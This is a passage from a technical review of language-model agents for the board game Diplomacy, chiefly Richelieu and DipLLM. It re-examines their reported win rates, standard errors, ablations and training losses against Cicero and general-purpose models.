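The rates look low because they count only outright wins, and more than half of the games had none. In the setting with four Richelieu agents, about 45% of games had an outright winner. If the two agents were equally good, each of the seven seats would win about 6.5% of games, not the usual baseline of 14.3%.

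Guan and colleagues don't give any error bars, but the rates allow a rough calculation. Let $P_R$ be the share of games that any Richelieu agent won and $n_R$ the number of Richelieu seats, with $P_C$ and $n_C$ as the equivalents for Cicero. At most one seat can win a game, so for $N$ games and a gap of $d$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{P_R}{n_R^2}+\frac{P_C}{n_C^2}-d^2\right)}$$

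With four Richelieu seats, $P_R$ is $4 \times 6.83\% = 27.3\%$ and $P_C$ is $3 \times 6.03\% = 18.1\%$. The gap between the per-seat rates is 0.80 percentage points, which is 1.3 times its standard error of 0.61 points over 1,000 games. In the other setting, the gap of 0.60 points is about equal to its standard error. Chance often produces differences of this size.

Combining the settings gives slightly stronger evidence of a difference between the agents. The average gap is 0.70 points with a standard error of 0.43, and two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. An average gap of 0.70 points would reach two standard errors with roughly 1,500 games per setting, or 3,000 in total.

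First places are more informative, since they include games in which an agent finished with the most centres but did not win. Richelieu's lead in first places is about two to three standard errors, where one standard error is about 0.9 points. This is decent evidence that Richelieu finished first more often than Cicero, though it's unclear whether it also won more often.

All of this assumes 1,000 games in each setting. Guan and colleagues write that they "typically" ran 1,000 rounds, but they don't list the number for each experiment. Running that many would have been a very large undertaking, since at three million tokens per game, as in Welfare Diplomacy, one setting would have used three billion tokens. With only 100 games, the standard errors would be about three times as large, and even the lead in first places could easily be due to chance.

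The calculation also treats the games as independent. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language-model evaluations, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated samples of the same test item. Richelieu's games may have a similar problem because its agents draw on a memory from earlier self-play. A thousand games with one memory measure how well that memory works, but another round of self-play could produce a better or worse one.

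Another assumption is that both agents played each power about equally often. In tests by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero's results depended heavily on which power it played, so even a modest imbalance could explain a gap of less than one percentage point.

But it is already impressive that a prompted agent at least held its own against Cicero, because Guan and colleagues used no human games and trained no networks, while Cicero needed both. This doesn't show that Richelieu would do as well as Cicero against people. Meta built Cicero to predict and talk to humans, and a language model with a list of sub-goals may write and move in ways that were absent from Cicero's training data. Some of Richelieu's success could therefore come from being an unfamiliar opponent.

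### No-press games and AutoGPT

Richelieu also outscored Cicero and several earlier game-specific agents in no-press games, which suggests that its strength isn't limited to negotiation. Guan and colleagues show the relative scores as a heat map, which makes exact numbers hard to read, so the result supports a ranking more than any particular margin. The games also mixed several kinds of agent, and a player can do well in such games by exploiting the weaker ones. A one-against-six test would have made it easier to compare Richelieu with each of the others.

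The remaining opponent was AutoGPT, an open-source program that has a language model divide a goal into tasks and work through them. Richelieu did better in full-press games. AutoGPT has no steps designed for Diplomacy, so this comparison is better evidence about the scaffold than the games against Cicero are. It indicates that a language model needs more than a general way of planning to match Richelieu. But Richelieu had several advantages at once, including strategy advice and a memory of earlier games, and the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

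### What each module added

Guan and colleagues ran an ablation, which tests a system with parts missing. They started with a version that had none of Richelieu's modules and added them one at a time. The complete agent's win rate of 6.7% matches its win rate in the games with three Richelieu seats and four copies of Cicero. The standard errors below assume that every version played 1,000 games in that arrangement.

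| Version | Win rate | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 0.4% | – | – |
| Social reasoning added | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Sub-goals added | 3.3% | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| Negotiation steps added | 3.8% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Reflection with memory added | 5.2% | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| Self-play added | 6.7% | 1.5 | 0.57 |

Without any modules, the model's three seats together would have won about 12 games in 1,000, while players as good as their opponents would have won close to 200. The model could play but hardly ever won, which fits the passive play that Mukobi and colleagues saw in standard Diplomacy.

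Social reasoning alone barely changed this. The gain of 0.3 points, or about nine more wins, is less than two standard errors. Social reasoning may still be useful when combined with sub-goals, which the agent lacked at this stage. It could note that Russia was dangerous, but it had no plan that the observation might affect.

Sub-goals made the largest difference, raising the number of wins from about 21 to 99. The gain is more than seven times its standard error, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. One possible explanation for such a large effect is that a preference for immediate gains had been holding the model back. Another is that a written aim mainly helps the model make its orders consistent with one another, whether or not the aim is far-sighted. Giving the agent reasonable-sounding sub-goals chosen at random would test this. If the agent still improved, the quality of the long-term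 plan would matter less than having one.

The negotiation steps added only 0.5 points, about one standard error. This is consistent with the games among copies of Cicero, where messages had a tiny effect. If Cicero's play depends little on what others write to it, even very good messages won't lead to many more wins. The same steps might help more against humans.

Reflection added 1.4 points and self-play added 1.5. Each gain is between two and three standard errors, so neither is certain on its own. But both depend on the memory, and their combined gain of 2.9 points is more than five standard errors. Together, they added about as much as sub-goals did.

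The researchers added the modules in one fixed order, so the gain from each module may not reflect its value. Reflection had to come after sub-goals because it needs a sub-goal to criticise, and self-play is of little use until the agent can consult its memory. The other two modules could have come at any point, which leaves 20 possible orders, of which the ablation covers one. Social reasoning might have looked much more valuable if it had come last, when the agent had plans that better information could improve. Removing one module at a time from the complete agent would show how much the finished system depends on each.

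Some of the gain from the modules might come from extra computation. Each version in the ablation after the first generally makes more calls to the model or reads more text per turn than the one before, and no version uses the same amount of computation in a less structured way. Still, the scaffold as a whole raised the win rate from 0.4% to 6.7%, a difference of about 14 standard errors. The evidence that the scaffold helps is much stronger than the evidence that Richelieu is better than Cicero.

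### How well Richelieu reads other players

An agent might misjudge its neighbours and still play well, so its win rate can't show whether its social reasoning is correct. To check the reasoning directly, Guan and colleagues used games in which every player was a Richelieu agent. Each agent writes a list of its friends, enemies and intentions as part of its turn, so the researchers could compare one agent's beliefs about a player with what that player had written about itself. Cicero keeps no such list, so games against it don't allow this comparison.

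The agents judged relationships correctly 85.7% of the time and intentions 74.7% of the time, even though they could not see each other's private notes and could lie in their messages.

But agents of the same design are unusually easy for one another to predict, because they receive the same instructions and strategy advice and so tend to describe a position in similar terms and draw similar conclusions from it. An agent might do quite well by simply asking itself what it would do in the other player's place. This approach would fail against a player with different habits, such as the exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy, which talked like a peaceful GPT-4 agent while it prepared to attack.

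The percentages also depend on how varied the correct answers were. If 80% of the relationships were hostile, for example, an agent that always answered "enemy" would be right 80% of the time, and 85.7% would be only a small improvement. Intentions are harder to score because two descriptions can overlap. "Contain Russia" and "take Warsaw" might count as the same intention or as different ones.

A more demanding test would have Richelieu predict the orders of unfamiliar players. Orders become public at the end of each turn, so researchers could score the predictions without seeing anyone's private notes. They could do the same for humans and Cicero.

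## DipLLM: an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on search results

Unlike Richelieu, DipLLM stores what it learns about Diplomacy in the weights of its language model. Xu and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to reproduce the choices of an equilibrium search. The finished agent plays only no-press games, and in most of its tests it doesn't search.

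### Choosing orders one unit at a time

On every turn, a program called TextDiplomacy converts the board into text. It lists each power's armies, fleets and unoccupied supply centres, then the empty areas, then the orders all seven players gave on the previous turn. The prompt ends with a request for one unit's order. The next prompt repeats the board, adds the order the model has just chosen, and ends with a request for the next unit's order. After the last unit, the program combines the orders and sends them to the game engine.

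In an example from the paper, Turkey has four units in the spring of 1905 and has already chosen orders for three. An army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea will support an attack on Greece by the fleet in the Ionian Sea, and a fleet in the Black Sea will support the army in Bulgaria. The prompt then lists six candidate orders for the Ionian fleet. The fleet can move to the Adriatic, Greece, Naples or Tunisia, or support an attack on Greece by either the army in Bulgaria or the fleet in the Aegean.

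Only the move to Greece uses the two supports. On the previous turn, Turkey had attacked Greece with one support, but Austria had held it with support from Serbia, making it two against two. A second support makes it three against two, so the attack succeeds if Austria repeats its defence. A model that chose the fleet's order without seeing the others could easily waste both supports.

A power with five units and six options for each has $6^5$, or 7,776, possible sets of orders. DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time, so it considers only 30 options. It can still arrive at any of the 7,776 sets without comparing them all. Xu and colleagues motivate this approach by saying that players control up to 34 units, twice the real maximum of 17. Even with 17 units, DipLLM would consider 102 options, while there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible sets of orders.

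DipNet also gave its orders unit by unit, so the factorisation isn't new to Diplomacy. Unlike DipNet, a language model can read the earlier orders and the candidates as ordinary text.

The short list of candidates rules out some legal orders before DipLLM chooses. A fleet in the Ionian Sea can move to nine neighbouring areas, but the prompt offers only four of them and leaves out the option to hold. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the candidates are chosen during play. Their search settings also allow six candidates per unit, so the list may well come from DipNet's most probable orders, as it would in the search. In that case, DipLLM chooses among orders that a network trained on human games already rates as likely.

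### A target for each unit

The search evaluates complete sets of orders, while the model chooses one order at a time. Xu and colleagues therefore need a target policy for single units. They start from the piKL-Hedge rule, applied to a set of orders $a^{1:D}$ for all $D$ units of one player in position $s$:

$$\pi^*(a^{1:D} \mid s) \propto \exp\{\beta \log \tau(a^{1:D} \mid s) + Q(s, a^{1:D})\}$$

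As before, $\tau$ is the anchor policy and $Q$ the expected value. The value of giving order $a^d$ to unit $d$, after the orders already chosen, is then

$$Q^d(s, a^{1:d-1}, a^d) = \log \sum_{a^{d+1:D}} \exp\{Q(s, a^{1:D}) + \beta \log \tau(a^{1:D} \mid s)\}$$

The sum covers every combination of orders that the remaining units could still receive, so an order scores well if it leaves good options for the others. For the last unit, nothing remains to sum over. The target policy for one unit gives each option a probability in proportion to the exponential of its value:

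$$\pi^{d,*}(a^d \mid s, a^{1:d-1}) = \frac{\exp\{Q^d(s, a^{1:d-1}, a^d)\}}{\sum_{a} \exp\{Q^d(s, a^{1:d-1}, a)\}}$$

In an invented example, suppose France has two armies. It first orders the army in Paris to either Burgundy or Picardy, then orders the army in Marseilles either to hold or to support a move from Paris to Burgundy. Each of the four possible sets of orders has the weight $\exp\{Q + \beta \log \tau\}$, and the four weights add up to 12.

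| Paris | Marseilles | Weight | Joint policy | Product of the unit choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy | Support | 6 | 50.0% | 8/12 × 6/8 = 50.0% |
| Burgundy | Hold | 2 | 16.7% | 8/12 × 2/8 = 16.7% |
| Picardy | Support | 1 | 8.3% | 4/12 × 1/4 = 8.3% |
| Picardy | Hold | 3 | 25.0% | 4/12 × 3/4 = 25.0% |

The two sets with a move to Burgundy have a combined weight of 8, so that move has a value of $\log 8$, or 2.08. The move to Picardy has a value of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Paris therefore moves to Burgundy with probability 8/12, and Marseilles then supports the move with probability 6/8. If Marseilles supported Burgundy at its overall rate of 7/12 regardless of the order for Paris, France would combine a move to Picardy with a useless support for Burgundy 19.4% of the time instead of 8.3%.

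Theorem 1 in the paper states that the probabilities of the units' individual choices multiply to give the joint policy. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any number of units in any sequence, as long as the unit values are exact. Exact values take a lot of computation, though, because for the first of five units with six options each, every value is a sum over the 1,296 combinations of orders for the other four. The factorisation makes choosing an order easy, but it does so by moving the combinatorial work into calculating the values.

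### The convergence theorem

Theorem 2 states that in two-player zero-sum games, if both players keep updating their policies towards this target, their average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, neither player can gain more than the larger of the two players' values of $\beta\delta$ by changing strategy alone. Here $\delta$ is the logarithm of $1/\tau(a)$ for the set of orders with the lowest probability under the anchor. If that probability is one in a thousand, $\delta$ is 6.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is 0.69, which is a very loose guarantee in a game worth at most one point.

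Diplomacy has seven players, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The proof builds on a result by Jacob and colleagues that has the same limit. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that outside two-player zero-sum games, regret minimisation (the family of methods that includes piKL-Hedge) may not reach a Nash equilibrium, although it still sometimes produces good policies in practice.

Xu and colleagues argue that insights from two-player games generalise well to games with more players. Cicero gives this claim some support, but DORA is a reason for caution, because self-play led it to a strategy incompatible with those of agents that started from human data. DipLLM is probably less prone to this problem because its target includes a human anchor. That inference rests on experience with earlier agents rather than on the theorem.

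The proof also relies on the algorithm of Jacob and colleagues, which divides the exponent by the anchor's weight. The rule printed in the DipLLM paper omits this division. The difference is large when the weight is 0.1 and the anchor considers two sets of orders equally likely, one worth one point and the other worth nothing. The original algorithm then makes the better set $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the worse one, while the printed rule makes it only $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely.

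If the values are expected scores between 0 and 1, a search that followed the printed rule would hardly distinguish good orders from bad ones. But the paper's only plot of a search policy shows most of the probability on two moves, so the software probably uses the original algorithm or values on a larger scale.

### Where the training data comes from

DipNet generates the positions by playing games. In each position, piKL-Hedge considers 50 candidate sets of orders and runs for 256 iterations, with DipNet as the anchor and a weight $\beta$ of 0.1. A value network already trained by reinforcement learning estimates how good the results would be. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent stayed close to human play but was weaker than with much smaller weights, so DipLLM's labels probably lean towards human-like play.

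A program then splits each set of orders into one training example per unit. Each example contains the board text, the orders chosen so far, the order for this unit and its value. Xu and colleagues train Llama on these examples for five passes with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. This takes much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

To avoid the computationally intensive sums, DipLLM replaces the exact unit value with the value of the complete set of orders, $Q + \beta \log \tau$. Every order in a set therefore gets the same value. That value can't be higher than the exact one, because one term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the whole sum.

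Xu and colleagues call this bound tight and say it is exact for the best set of orders. That is true only if all other ways of completing the set have negligible weight. In the French example, the exact value of the move to Burgundy is 2.08. The approximation gives 1.79 when Marseilles supports the move and 0.69 when it holds, so the same order has two values depending on what the other army does. Averaging over many examples will partly reduce this discrepancy. For the first of five units, the gap between the exact and approximate values can reach $\log 1296$, or 7.2, but only if all 1,296 continuations are equally good.

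### What the loss function trains

DipLLM's training maximises the average of

$$\log \pi_\phi(a^d \mid s, a^{1:d-1}) \cdot \exp\{Q^d(s, a^{1:d-1}, a^d)\}$$

over the dataset, where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model's policy. The logarithm on its own would give ordinary imitation, in which the model learns to give the recorded orders a high probability. The exponential makes orders with higher values count for more. Xu and colleagues derive this loss by starting from the difference between the target policy and the model's policy, measured as a KL divergence, and trying to minimise it. However, two steps in the derivation change what the model learns.

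DipLLM's training loss omits the denominator of the target policy. This is harmless within a single position, because it scales the target for every order by the same amount. But the denominator varies between positions, so omitting it gives more weight to positions where all the values are high, which are mostly those where the player is already doing well. This wouldn't affect a model that could fit every position perfectly, but a real model can't, and DipLLM would tend to fit worse in positions where it is losing.

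Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, drop the same denominator from a more general reinforcement-learning method, but they first subtract a baseline from each value, the average return the player can expect from that position. An order's weight then depends on how far its value exceeds that average, so good positions no longer count for more simply because they are good. They found the baseline crucial in their experiments. They also cap the largest weights so that a few examples can't dominate the training. The published DipLLM loss includes neither the baseline nor the cap.

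The derivation also replaces a sum over all available orders with an average over the orders in the dataset. The two would agree if the dataset contained every order equally often. But Xu and colleagues describe sampling the orders from the search policy, which already favours high-value orders, and the exponential weight then favours them again.

Peng and colleagues show that weighted imitation of this kind leads to the sampling policy multiplied by the exponential weight. If the samples come from the search policy, DipLLM's training thus squares the target probabilities and rescales them. The weights in the French example change from 6, 2, 1 and 3 to 36, 4, 1 and 9:

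| Orders for Paris and Marseilles | Target | Result of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Burgundy, support | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Burgundy, hold | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Picardy, support | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Picardy, hold | 25.0% | 18.0% |

The trained agent would then play its most probable orders more often than the search does. This might make it stronger, easier to predict, or both. The theorems describe a policy that training with this loss doesn't quite produce, so DipLLM has to be judged by its results in games.

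Xu and colleagues checked in one position whether training moved the model closer to the search policy. In a plot of opening moves labeled as England's, the untrained model gave the search's two main choices a low probability, and the trained model gave them a much higher one. Those choices move an army from Munich to Silesia or the Ruhr, but the army in Munich is German at the start of the game, so the plot presumably shows Germany under the wrong name. The opening is also the easiest position to learn because every game begins with it.

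### Games against Cicero and earlier agents

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues put DipLLM in a pool with four game-specific agents and played only one-against-six games. One of the four was DNVI, which is trained much like DORA but starts from networks that imitate human games.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
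| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM came first, but none of the agents searched during these games. Cicero normally makes its final decisions by searching on every turn, so the table shows a version without that step. That version didn't need its dialogue model either. Xu and colleagues describe Cicero as a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but that is the size of the dialogue model, so it doesn't measure the size of DipLLM's opponent.

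The reported standard errors are 0.1 points for DipLLM's score and 0.3 for Cicero's, which would make a 2.2-point lead far too large to be due to chance. But the table's standard errors imply different numbers of games for three rates that should come from the same games. A win rate of 22.3% with a standard error of 0.2 points requires about 43,000 games. DipLLM's elimination rate has an error of 0.1 points, which requires about 200,000 games, and its survival rate has an error of 0.7 points, which requires only about 5,000.

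The errors may measure the variation between a few batches of games, which would make them rather unreliable. With 5,000 games per agent, DipLLM's lead of 1.8 points in wins would be about 2.2 standard errors. DipLLM would still probably be better than Cicero without search, but this would be much less certain than the table suggests.

The scores also depend on which agents are in the pool. Jacob and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, and their piKL-Hedge agent scored 32.9%. That score doesn't show that piKL-Hedge is stronger than DipLLM, because several of its opponents were weak imitation networks.

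They also explain that a mixed game tests how well an agent copes with varied opponents, while a one-against-six game tests whether a group of identical players can hold off a newcomer. DipLLM's main results all come from one-against-six games. Its pool didn't include Diplodocus, which had done well against humans in no-press games, or the DipNet-based search that produced DipLLM's training labels. Comparing DipLLM with that search would show how much skill the language model lost or gained by learning to imitate it.

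Xu and colleagues also tested DipLLM, playing without search, against six copies of Cicero that did search. They report that DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3% even as they increased the amount of search, and that DipLLM needed 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn. This is better evidence than the table because Cicero was closer to full strength.

In a smaller experiment, they added a little search to DipLLM:

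| Search rollouts | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The opponent is DipNet in the paper's text but Cicero in the caption. The caption is almost certainly right, because DipLLM scores 29.3% against six copies of DipNet elsewhere in the paper. If so, DipLLM without search scored 2.4 percentage points above an equal share of 14.3%, and ten rollouts added another 3.5 points. DipLLM therefore still gains a good deal from searching during the game, even though it learned from search results. Without search, it won 13.1% of games outright, which is less than an equal share, but some games probably ended without a winner.

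The paper describes one game in detail, in which DipLLM played England and Cicero played France. In 1909, armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French units busy while English fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. England took Spain by the end of 1910 and later the rest of France's territory. Xu and colleagues present this as a deliberate feint. The orders work well together across the two fronts, but DipLLM doesn't give reasons for them, so readers can't tell from the game whether it planned the deception or simply chose good moves each turn.

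### How performance grows with the number of games

Xu and colleagues also trained DipLLM and DipNet on subsets of the same data and tested each against six copies of the original DipNet. With very little data, DipNet did better, as expected of a network that had already learned from human games. DipLLM overtook it at around 100 training games and was 6.7 points ahead at 500.

If a typical game has about 20 movement phases and 30 units on the board, 500 games provide roughly 300,000 unit-level training examples. This makes it less surprising that a model with no previous training in Diplomacy could catch up so quickly.

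The comparison with DipNet supports the claim that DipLLM learns efficiently, but doesn't show why. DipLLM's lead could come from its general knowledge, its far larger size or the value-weighted loss, since DipNet used an older training method. Training both models with the same loss would at least remove the loss as a possible cause.

### Preference learning and PPO

As an alternative to training on search values, Xu and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They labelled the orders by the size of the rewards that followed. They also trained a version with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each of the three versions played against six copies of DipNet.

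| Training method | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM's value-weighted loss | 29.3% | 25.2% | 29.0% |
| PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 34.4% |
| DPO | 1.2% | 0.7% | 61.1% |

With DPO, the model scored far below the 9.9% it achieved in the ablation when it chose orders unit by unit without fine-tuning, so preference training seems to have made it worse. Xu and colleagues blame noisy labels, since it is often unclear which of two orders is better when the result depends on several units and a long-term plan.

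This is plausible because a sound order can come just before a disaster that another player caused, and DPO would then teach the model to avoid that order. The search is less vulnerable to this error because it tries each set of orders against many possible replies. Its values also measure how much better one set is than another, whereas standard DPO uses only their ranking.

PPO did fairly well, and its gap to DipLLM is small enough that better tuning might close it. The paper gives few details of either trial, so it is only weak evidence that DipLLM's loss is better in general.

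### The 1.5% claim

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that DipLLM surpassed Cicero with 1.5% of the data Cicero required, and they repeat the figure without qualification in their summary for a general audience. In a footnote in the full paper, they explain that they estimated the data requirements of Cicero, DORA and DNVI from GPU use because the original papers give no exact numbers. For Cicero, they cite up to 448 GPUs for simulated games. Such an estimate depends on how many games a GPU can play in a given time, which varies with the hardware, the software and the amount of search per turn.

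The percentage also leaves out most of the data that DipLLM depends on. DipNet learned from about 150,000 human games and supplied the positions and the anchor policy for DipLLM's training. The search used a value network trained separately with reinforcement learning. Llama's general training text probably also included some writing about Diplomacy.

If the 500 games in the data-size test are DipLLM's whole dataset, the estimate implies about 33,000 games for Cicero. DipNet learned from more than four times as many human games. Counting those games toward DipLLM's total would make it larger than Cicero's, unless the human games behind Cicero were also counted.

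The small dataset is still an advantage for anyone who already has these components, since a few hundred labelled games were enough to turn a general language model into a strong no-press player. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DipLLM relies on data from other models and suggest that it could generate its own through self-play. DipNet would then not have to play the games, but DipLLM would still need some model of human play as an anchor. Without one, it might develop conventions as peculiar as DORA's.

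## DipLLM's tests of prompted against fine-tuned agents

For their main results, Xu and colleagues compared DipLLM with programs built specifically for Diplomacy. They also tested it against other agents based on language models, and tested versions of DipLLM with parts removed. These additional tests come closest to a direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning in Diplomacy, although the agents differ in more than their weights.

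### The Prompt and SFT baselines

The paper's Prompt agent uses a language model without further training and, like Richelieu, uses social reasoning, sub-goals and reflection. Xu and colleagues describe it in one sentence and don't say which model it runs on. They name Llama 3 8B as the backbone of their own framework, which may or may not include this baseline. They also don't mention any self-play to fill the agent's memory, or show the prompt that asks it for orders.

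The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) agent was trained on the same data as DipLLM but writes the orders for all its units in one step. It may also have used a different loss, since its name suggests ordinary imitation instead of DipLLM's value-weighted loss. An agent that chose orders one unit at a time but learned by ordinary imitation would show how much the weighting matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

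Both baselines did poorly in one-against-six games, so Xu and colleagues left them out of the main table to keep the pool of opponents competitive. Weak opponents would have raised the other agents' scores without revealing much about them. But DipNet stayed in the pool with a score of 1.8%, so the standard for inclusion was low. Leaving out the baselines also meant that the main table included no prompted agents.

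### The ablation

The ablation compared four versions of the agent, with or without fine-tuning and with or without factorisation (choosing orders one unit at a time). Each version played alone against six copies of DipNet.

| Factorisation | Fine-tuning | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
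| Yes | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

An equal share would be 14.3%, so only the complete agent did better than its opponents. The version with fine-tuning alone is probably very similar to the SFT baseline, since it also trained on complete sets of orders and wrote them in a single step. It never won, and it lost all its centres in four games out of five.

Fine-tuning and factorisation together added 29.2 points. Fine-tuning alone added 0.6 points and factorisation alone added 9.7, so most of the gain (18.9 points) appeared only when both were present. Fine-tuning's share of the total therefore depends on the order in which the changes are added. It accounts for 2% if it comes first and 67% (19.5 points) if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives it about a third, but that is only a convention.

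Fine-tuning roughly quadrupled the score of the one-step version and tripled that of the unit-by-unit version, so the effects of fine-tuning and factorisation come close to multiplying. The factor of four is imprecise, because a rounded score of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning helped even without factorisation, but the one-step agent was so weak that the gain was small in absolute terms.

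The elimination rates support this reading. Fine-tuning alone reduced eliminations from 95.7% to 80.8% but hardly affected the score. Under the sum-of-squares rule, a player who survives with one supply centre scores about 0.5% at best, so an agent can learn to survive much longer and still score close to zero.

### Factorisation is a scaffold

The version with factorisation alone runs on Llama's original weights, so it is a prompted agent. It differs from the bare model in its prompts, which cover one unit at a time and include a short list of candidate orders. Factorisation is therefore a scaffold, and adding it to the bare model helped far more than fine-tuning the bare model did.

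Xu and colleagues argue that the number of possible combinations of orders overwhelms a model that has to choose them all at once. This can't be the whole explanation if the one-step model writes its orders as text, because it then also produces them one after another, and each can depend on the ones before it. One long answer can represent the same joint policies as a series of short ones.

The candidate lists may matter more. With them, the model doesn't have to work out which provinces are adjacent or which orders are legal, and DipNet may already have filtered out the worst options. The paper doesn't specify whether the one-step versions received any candidates. If they didn't, the 9.7 points measure the combined effect of asking separate questions and supplying candidates.

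Researchers could separate these effects fairly easily. They could give the one-step model the lists for all its units at once and ask for one order from each. They could also have a program pick from the same lists at random. If random picks scored 5% against six DipNets, for example, about half of the untrained model's 9.9% would be due to the lists rather than Llama's judgement.

Factorisation also gives fine-tuning more examples, each with a much shorter answer. The 500 games contain roughly 300,000 single-unit orders, which make up at most 70,000 complete sets, one for each of the seven powers in each phase. The unit-by-unit version therefore trains on at least four times as many examples, which could be one reason why fine-tuning improved it by so many more points.

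### Fine-tuning with the same prompts

The two unit-by-unit versions offer the best comparison for the effect of fine-tuning, because they share a model and a scaffold and differ only in their weights. Fine-tuning raised the score from 9.9%, about two thirds of an equal share, to 29.4%, about twice an equal share. The ablation has no error bars, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance unless Xu and colleagues ran very few games.

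The test favours the fine-tuned version in some ways. Its training labels came from a search anchored to DipNet, and it then faced six DipNets, so it had learned good replies to almost exactly these opponents. DipLLM's results against Cicero show that its skill isn't limited to beating DipNet, but fine-tuning might help less against an opponent that the search did not model.

The prompt also suits a fine-tuned model better. It ends mid-sentence, just before the order, so the model has to answer immediately. DipLLM's fine-tuning used this format in every example, but a model without fine-tuning would probably do better if it could reason first. A stronger prompted agent might reason about its neighbours and sub-goals, as Richelieu does, and then choose from the candidate lists. The paper doesn't test this combination unless its Prompt baseline worked this way.

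### Games against o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o

Xu and colleagues also compared DipLLM with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1. The last two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o normally answers directly.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Most centres | Survived without winning | Eliminated |
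|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 49.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 57.9% |

These were probably one-against-six games too, because the four agents' scores average 23.8%, and they would have averaged 14.3% if the agents had shared the seven seats equally. The score of 16.3% for o3-mini is an average over different opponents, and o3-mini may have earned much of it against GPT-4o. It therefore doesn't show that o3-mini was competitive against DipLLM.

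The paper doesn't explain how Xu and colleagues prompted the three models. If each model received DipLLM's candidate lists and one question per unit, the table mostly compares their judgement. If they had to write all their orders from a description of the board, the table may largely reflect how well they handled the format. In the ablation, a change of this kind raised the same Llama model's result from 0.2% to 9.9%, a larger relative difference than the one between GPT-4o and DipLLM.

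As in the main table, the standard errors probably don't come from counting independent games. An error as small as the one reported for DeepSeek-R1's win rate would require at least 43,000 games, and R1 would have had to reason through more than 800,000 turns as the lone player.

The figures in DipLLM's own row are inconsistent. Its win rate is 69.7%, but its "most centres" figure is 68.2%. A player who wins outright always has the most centres, so the second figure should be at least 69.7% if it includes wins. If it excludes wins, it should be at most 27.1%, the share of games that DipLLM survived without winning. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from different games.

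DipLLM's lead is large enough to remain despite such problems. Even with only 50 games per agent, the gap in wins between DipLLM and o3-mini would be almost seven standard errors. But the three general models came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so the table is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a small fine-tuned model could beat well-known general models of that time under one unknown set of prompts.

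### Why Richelieu's method succeeded in one paper and failed in the other

Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu scored about 10% higher than Cicero in no-press games, in relative terms (such as 15.7% against 14.3%). When Xu and colleagues tested an agent with the same techniques in no-press games, it did so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Both results could be correct, because Xu and colleagues used a re-creation of Richelieu and the tests differed in several ways.

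The papers score games differently, but this probably matters little, because an agent that does very badly under one rule won't come out best under the other. Guan and colleagues used C-Diplo, a scoring system from human tournaments that distributes 99 points per game. An outright winner gets 93 points and everyone else gets one. In a draw, the top three players get 37, 14 and 7 points, and every player also gets one point for taking part and one for each centre. In the example position with France on 12 centres and Turkey on nine, France would get 50 points, or 50.5%, compared with 50.3% under the sum-of-squares rule. Turkey would get 24.2% instead of 28.3%.

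The choice of opponents is a more serious difference. Richelieu played in mixed games that included several weak agents, while the re-created agent faced six copies of one opponent. DORA's results suggest that this can matter a lot, since it averaged 13% in games with six different humans but only 2.2% alone against six human-started agents. An agent that did well in mixed games could still score poorly against six copies of one opponent.

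Xu and colleagues switched off Cicero's search in these games, which should have made it easier to beat, so its search settings can't explain why the re-created agent did badly. Guan and colleagues don't describe how much search their copy of Cicero used. If limited search weakened it, that might help explain why the original Richelieu did well, and would make Richelieu's lead less impressive.

The lack of messages doesn't explain much either. Richelieu's negotiation steps and credibility scores have no messages to use in a no-press game, but the original agent had none either when it outscored Cicero. Their absence would matter only if the re-created agent kept prompting itself about messages and produced false conclusions because there were none.

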